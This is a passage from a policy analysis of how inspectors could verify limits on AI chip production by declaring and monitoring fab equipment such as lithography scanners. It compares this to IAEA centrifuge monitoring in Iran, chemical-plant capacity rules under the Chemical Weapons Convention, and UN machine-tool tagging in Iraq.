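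Nothing on the list should leave a site between the announcement of an inspection and its end. In countries that have accepted the IAEA's stronger rules, inspectors can give as little as two hours' notice for some visits, down from 24 hours. Either notice period would be short enough for scanners, which take more than a day to dismantle and remove. A bonder might be removed within two hours, so inspectors would need to watch the exits as soon as they arrived.

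Chambers change too often for a separate notice each time. Suppose a fab alters 2% of its 400 chambers each month and updates its declaration every 90 days, the interval that Scher and colleagues propose for chips. Just before an update, about 24 entries could be out of date, more than the 20 false ones in the sampling example. An inspector who found a mismatch could not tell whether the fab was cheating or had changed the chamber since its last update. The IAEA's "mailbox" declarations, which operators file as events happen and cannot change later, could partly solve this problem. A fab could record each chamber change this way, and inspectors would open the file when they arrived.

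Inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on crated scanners, as the IAEA does for stored nuclear material. If a seal was still intact at the next visit, they would not need to reopen the crate.

Disposal needs more care, because an owner could report a scanner as scrapped and keep using it. For chips, Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction in person or by camera, or that owners store old chips until they are obsolete. Storage would not work for scanners, which stay useful for decades. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction of the hardest parts to replace, such as the optics, and record their serial numbers. If only the frame were crushed, the remaining parts could be reused in another machine. The Shenzhen prototype reportedly contained parts from older ASML machines.

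If an owner sold the scanner instead, it would stay on the seller's list until the buyer's government confirmed its arrival. Under the draft treaty, the technical body oversees the closure or conversion of a monitored chip plant, and monitoring then ends. Monitoring of tools should end only once every machine in the building has a new address or a disposal record. Otherwise, a state could declare a fab closed and restart it after the inspectors left.

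## Precedents from centrifuges, chemical plants and machine tools

Inspectors have never tracked the machines in a chip fab, but they have tracked other production equipment. The IAEA monitored Iran's uranium centrifuges for just over five years under an agreement that capped their number. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare how much certain plants can produce. In the 1990s, UN inspectors kept a list of machine tools in Iraq. The Iran agreement is the closest precedent for declaring scanners, because it limited the machines as well as what they produced.

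### Separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. One machine raises the share of uranium-235 only a little, so a plant connects many in a cascade. The cascade separates its feed into enriched uranium and a depleted remainder called tails.

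Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If *F*, *P* and *T* are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and *f*, *p* and *t* are their fractions of uranium-235, then:

> separative work = *P* × V(*p*) + *T* × V(*t*) − *F* × V(*f*)
>
> where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. With tails at 0.3%, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67%, a level used in reactor fuel, takes 8.2 kilograms of natural uranium and 4.7 SWU. Producing a kilogram at 90%, which is suitable for a bomb, takes 193 SWU.

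A plant's capacity is then:

> SWU per year = number of machines × SWU per machine per year

Converting centrifuges to enriched uranium works like converting scanners to wafers. The separative work units (SWU) a centrifuge produces in a year correspond to the passes a scanner makes in a year, and the SWU needed for a kilogram of enriched uranium correspond to the passes needed for a wafer.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report to its board, lists what went into and came out of Iran's Fordow plant between 8 February and 16 May 2025, which allows a rough estimate of the work each centrifuge does. About 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, Iran's oldest model, took in 442 kilograms of UF6 at 5% enrichment and produced 68 kilograms at 20%, or about 0.6 separative work units (SWU) a year each. Another 870 of the newer IR-6 centrifuges made 229 kilograms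 at 5% from natural uranium, or about 4.8 SWU a year each if the tails were at 0.3%. The IAEA gives only upper bounds for the enrichment levels and the numbers of machines, but an IR-6 seems to do about eight times the work of an IR-1.

### The limits on Iran's centrifuges

Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. For ten years, the agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at its main plant, Natanz. At 0.62 separative work units per year each, those machines could make about 670 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67% in a year, or 16 kilograms enriched to 90%. Limiting the number of machines could not control which of these Iran made, so the agreement also limited the product. For 15 years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or keep more than 300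 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to that level.

Natanz had held over 16,000 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Iran moved about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m model into a storage hall there, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. Iran could remove a stored centrifuge only to replace a broken one of the same type, after inspectors confirmed the failure.

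The agreement also made a restart slower. Iran had to remove centrifuges along with their pipework, valves and power inverters. In one test cascade, it had to take out the rotors and inject epoxy resin into the pipes. Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow but no nuclear material there for 15 years.

To keep better machines from undermining the count, the agreement named the models Iran could test and set limits for each, such as a single IR-5 or a cascade of up to ten IR-4s. A joint commission had to approve any new design before mechanical testing. The parties also had to agree on a template for describing each type and a procedure for measuring the performance of the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4. Without such measurements, Iran could have raised output by improving the IR-1 while staying at 5,060 machines. An agreement on scanners would face the same problem with upgrades, which is the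 reason for weighting the count.

The agreement's rules on centrifuge parts were meant to last 20 years, longer than its other rules on centrifuges. Iran had to list all its rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges) and bellows (the flexible joints between tubes), and inspectors could count and number every one. Iran also had to declare the equipment that made these parts, including the flow-forming machines that press metal into thin tubes, and let the IAEA monitor it. The agreement therefore covered the centrifuges, the parts that were hardest to make, and the tools for making those parts. The equivalent for chipmaking would be to track scanners, their optics and light sources, and the machines that polish the mirrors.

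### Installed machines and running machines

By 2025 Iran had abandoned the limits, but inspectors could still enter its enrichment plants under an older safeguards agreement. The IAEA's report lists planned, installed and operating cascades in separate columns. The IAEA counts a cascade as operating only if Iran has fed it with UF6 to collect an enriched product, so a cascade spinning empty would count as installed. The table adds up the full-sized cascades at all three plants in late May 2025.

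| Model | Installed cascades | Operating cascades |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 42 | 42 |
| IR-2m | 40 | 32 |
| IR-4 | 24 | 13 |
| IR-6 | 18 | 14 |
| Mixed IR-4 and IR-6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 125 | 102 |

All 23 cascades that were not operating contained advanced machines, so comparing only the totals would understate the unused capacity.

Installing a cascade can be much quicker than bringing it into use. In June 2024 Iran told the IAEA that it would add eight IR-6 cascades at Fordow within three to four weeks. Inspectors found two in place within two days and four after about two weeks, but Iran had not said when it would start feeding them, according to The News International's *Iran installs half of planned new centrifuges at Fordow*. Nearly a year later, five of the eight were enriching uranium. The other three had not begun passivation, a preparatory run before production, which made them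 similar to a scanner that has not yet qualified.

New centrifuge models made a plain count of machines much less useful. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) put the number of advanced centrifuges in Iran at nearly 7,400. A year later, Iran had 83 cascades of advanced centrifuges, or roughly 14,000 machines at 164 to 174 per cascade.

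Natanz's main plant had 101 centrifuge cascades in May 2025. If each had 174 machines, the total was about 17,600, only 9% more than before the 2015 agreement. But 65 of those cascades used advanced models. If an advanced machine had four times the capacity of the older IR-1 (a cautious figure, half the ratio estimated for the IR-6), the plant's total capacity had risen 2.7-fold.

Iran also increased its output of highly enriched uranium without adding centrifuges. In December 2024 it began feeding two IR-6 cascades at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%. Their output of 60% enriched uranium rose sharply, to over 34 kilograms a month. Producing a kilogram at 60% takes about 17 separative work units (SWU) from 5% feed but about 5 from 20% feed, because other centrifuges have already done part of the enrichment.

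A fab could do something similar with unfinished wafers. If it set wafers aside after 15 of their 20 EUV passes, each would need only a quarter of the usual EUV scanner time to finish. The same scanners could then complete wafers four times as fast until the stock ran out, if the other tools kept up and the wafers did not spoil in storage. Inspectors would therefore have to count unfinished wafers as well as chips waiting for packaging.

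### How the agreement ended

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began dropping its commitments under the deal, and in February 2021 it stopped implementing them. Inspectors could still count machines in the enrichment halls, but they lost access to the workshops that made rotors and could no longer confirm what was in storage. In June 2022 Iran removed the IAEA's cameras and other monitoring equipment. The IAEA says it has lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has made, and will not be able to restore that knowledge.

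Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. The three plants had over 20,000 centrifuges at the time, according to the September edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and Iran suspended cooperation on 2 July.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the agreement, was due to expire in October 2025. A few weeks earlier, Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the agreement to bring back the earlier UN sanctions. Iran and the IAEA had signed a new inspection deal in Cairo in September, but Iran declared it terminated on 20 November.

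More American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. In June, the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could not provide any information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory. Iranian officials have said that damage to the plants stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but inspectors have been unable to check this claim. In November 2026 they still had access only to the Bushehr power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, which calls the 2015 agreement defunct.

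Iran withdrew access publicly, and the IAEA could date the loss of each kind of information, so these events do not mean that the counting method failed. But counting could not keep Iran or the United States in the agreement, and a verified list of centrifuges became less useful each month that the IAEA could not monitor the workshops.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines capacity

The Chemical Weapons Convention measures what a plant can make instead of counting its vessels and pumps. Article II defines production capacity as how much of a specific chemical a plant could make in a year, based on the process it uses or, if it is not yet running, plans to use.

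The measure of a plant's capacity is its "nameplate capacity", meaning its output under conditions "optimized for maximum quantity", as shown in one or more test runs. If no such figure exists, the measure is the plant's design capacity, a theoretical calculation of the same output.

A state that declares a former chemical weapons plant has to give the OPCW both the plant's capacity and the amount of each chemical it made. If a state declared a capacity of 600 tonnes a year and production of 200 (both numbers are invented), inspectors would still have to establish that the plant had really made so little. Comparing the two figures would prove one of them wrong only if declared production exceeded 600 tonnes.

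The convention also covers civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The British energy ministry (DESNZ) explains in its *OPCW inspection guidance* that the UK declares these plants in detail every year and that OPCW inspectors check a selection of sites around the world.

The chemical definition applies to a particular product, which would make it better in one respect than a scanner's rated throughput. A similar test for a fab would therefore use a real process, with its actual dose and number of passes. A fab might show that it could start 50,000 wafers a month on its 3 nm process, and declare that figure alongside the 40,000 it started last month. But chipmakers would have to run the test honestly, and Hua Hong's reported utilisation of 102.8% suggests that stated capacity isn't always a maximum.

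Basing capacity on the process in use would also let a fab making only phone processors declare no capacity for AI chips, even if it could switch to them by changing masks. An AI agreement would need to define capacity by what a fab could make on its existing process, whichever chips it was producing.

Capacity can also determine which plants the rules cover. The convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility excludes plants whose capacity for the relevant chemicals is below one tonne a year. A similar threshold for wafers could exempt university cleanrooms and small research lines, though inspectors would have to add up the capacity of small fabs under the same owner.

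The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains two more ideas that could be useful. It defines a production "unit" as the combination of equipment needed to make, process or consume a chemical, so there is no need to decide whether a reactor and its pumps count as one machine or several. It also distinguishes specialised equipment, such as the main production train of a weapons plant, from standard equipment used throughout the industry. A scanner would be standard equipment under this test, because nothing in its design is specific to AI chips. Bonders in an HBM plant are closer to specialised equipment.

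### Machine tools in Iraq

The flow-forming machines that Iran had to declare also have civilian uses, as do most lathes and milling machines. UN inspectors had faced this problem on a larger scale in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Baker notes that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Inspections at the time concentrated on declared nuclear sites.

The Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It assigned the nuclear work to the IAEA and most of the rest to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Inspectors destroyed equipment that the weapons programmes had used, but they could not destroy every machine that might be useful for weapons, because ordinary factories needed many of these machines.

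Iraq accepted a long-term monitoring plan in 1993. It had to declare sites and equipment that could be used for weapons and update the declarations every six months. Inspectors then visited the sites to establish what was there, put numbered tags on selected machines and installed cameras in some workshops. They returned without warning to check that the machines were still in place and being used as Iraq had declared. From 1996, both Iraq and the countries selling to it had to report sales of listed items, so inspectors could compare the two reports.

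The tags and cameras covered equipment inspectors already knew about. In 1995 Jordan intercepted missile guidance parts on their way to Iraq, which exposed secret buying that visits to workshops had not revealed. Earlier that year, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, had defected, which led the government to hand over a large collection of documents. These showed much more about its past biological and nuclear work than it had admitted. An inventory of current machines could not have shown what those machines had made years before.

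Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. They then found that Iraq had rebuilt missile-propellant casting chambers that UNSCOM had ordered destroyed. The owner of a scrapped scanner could likewise try to rebuild it.

After the 2003 invasion, looters stripped many of the sites. The IAEA told the Security Council in 2004 that precision machine tools it had once monitored had disappeared. American-led investigators found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, which is consistent with effective monitoring. But sanctions, the destruction of equipment and fear of being caught could also explain this, so the finding does not clearly show that tagging worked.

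### How scanners compare

The next table compares the three precedents with scanners. The entries for chemical plants and machine tools are generalisations, because each group covers many different kinds of equipment.

| | Centrifuges in Iran | Chemical plants | Machine tools in Iraq | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per machine | Similar within a model, but about eight times higher for the IR-6 than the IR-1 | Measured for a whole plant and one chemical | Depends entirely on the part | Depends on dose, passes and use, with EUV estimates differing fivefold |
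| Time to convert | Weeks to install a cascade, less to change its feed | Days to months, depending on the plant | Often hours, with new tooling and instructions | Days on the same process if the masks exist, much longer for a new process |
| Suppliers | Iran made its own | Many | Many | One for EUV, and one dominant seller for immersion |
| Physical traces of use | Uranium in the feed, product, tails and dust | Raw materials, products and residues | Parts, scrap and wear | Exposure counts, wafers and finished chips |
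| Civilian demand | Reactor fuel, from a small number of plants | Very large | Very large | Very large |

Scanners are the easiest of these machines to trace to a supplier. Iran could build centrifuges in workshops, so no foreign company had a complete list for inspectors to compare with Iran's. An EUV scanner is also far harder to hide than a centrifuge or lathe, and one undeclared scanner would matter much more than one undeclared centrifuge. New models have also changed output less for scanners than for centrifuges. Replacing an NXE:3600D scanner with the planned NXE:3800F would raise rated throughput by 63%, whereas replacing an IR-1 centrifuge with an IR-6 raises output about eightfold.

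The biggest difference between the Iran agreement and an agreement on scanners is civilian demand. Iran put more than two-thirds of the centrifuges at Natanz into storage because it could do without their output. Storing the same share of the world's EUV scanners would cut the supply of phones, computers and ordinary servers. In this respect scanners are closer to Iraq's machine tools, which ordinary factories also needed. Monitored storage is more realistic for scanners that no fab is using, such as any surplus immersion machines in China.

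### What could take the place of uranium

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can check the centrifuges against the uranium that passes through them. In the period covered by the IAEA's May report, the cascades making 60% uranium at Fordow took in 560 kilograms of UF6 and put out 167 kilograms of product and 397 kilograms of tails. The total output was within 1% of the feed, though only the product figure is based on the IAEA's own checks, and the others are Iran's estimates. If Iran had removed 50 kilograms of product from the records, the feed and output would no longer have matched. Inspectors can also take samples to measure the enrichment level, and wipe surfaces for particles that show whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond the level it declared.

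A fab's closest equivalent to this balance is a count of wafers. Suppose 10,000 enter production in a month, 9,400 come out finished, the fab scraps 300, and the number in production rises by 200. That leaves 100 missing, enough for 3,900 working H100-sized processors at 39 per wafer. Such a count could reveal that someone had secretly removed wafers from the fab, but not that the fab had processed wafers it never recorded, because blank wafers are an ordinary product that chipmakers use for everything. Exposure counters would help, since unrecorded wafers still have to pass through the scanners.

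Counting wafers gives only the quantity. To find out what they are, inspectors would need something that differs between an accelerator and a phone chip, as the enrichment level differs between reactor fuel and bomb material. Two things in a fab could serve this purpose:

- The masks carry the design itself, so a set of masks shows which chips a fab can print. It does not show how many, and an owner would regard the masks as among its most valuable secrets.
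- Finished wafers show the size and layout of the dies. Inspectors could examine a random sample under a microscope and estimate the share that carry large accelerator dies.

A fab that made AI accelerators last year and makes phone chips today might have no physical evidence of the earlier work, apart from old masks and scrapped wafers that the owner could destroy. By contrast, uranium dust can survive a clean-up and reveal past enrichment. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be a better marker of accelerator production, but only once the chips reached a packaging plant.

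Inspectors could use exposure counters, a wafer balance and samples of finished wafers to do much of what material accounting does in an enrichment plant. However, this would also give them the production figures that a tool declaration was supposed to keep private. Recording only whether a sampled die exceeded an agreed size could keep some of that information private, but an owner could evade this check by splitting an accelerator into smaller dies.

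### Rules worth copying

The Iran agreement's procedure for measuring centrifuge performance is a precedent for setting scanner weights by an agreed test. The parties could run this test at two or three exposure doses. The IAEA's definition of an operating cascade is also useful because it depends on something inspectors can observe. Similarly, a scanner could count as operating if it had exposed any wafer since the inspectors' last visit.

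Tracking parts would matter most for scanners made in China, because inspectors could not rely on foreign delivery records. China would have to declare its light sources and lenses, and perhaps the machines that make them. That would be a much larger concession than declaring finished scanners. Iran made a similar concession on its centrifuges in exchange for sanctions relief, but China is under less pressure, and its chipmakers would want assurance that the information would not help rivals or foreign governments.

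A limit on capacity would also need a limit on the product, as in Iran, because the same machines can make permitted or forbidden goods. For AI, the product limit could be a cap on accelerators or on the HBM available for them.

Scanner inspectors might recover from a break in access better than the IAEA has in Iran. If a state shut them out for four years and then let them return, ASML's records could show how many EUV scanners the company had delivered to that state, and inspectors could look for each one by serial number. They would have no such records for scanners the state had built itself during the gap, just as the IAEA has none for the centrifuges Iran has built since 2021.
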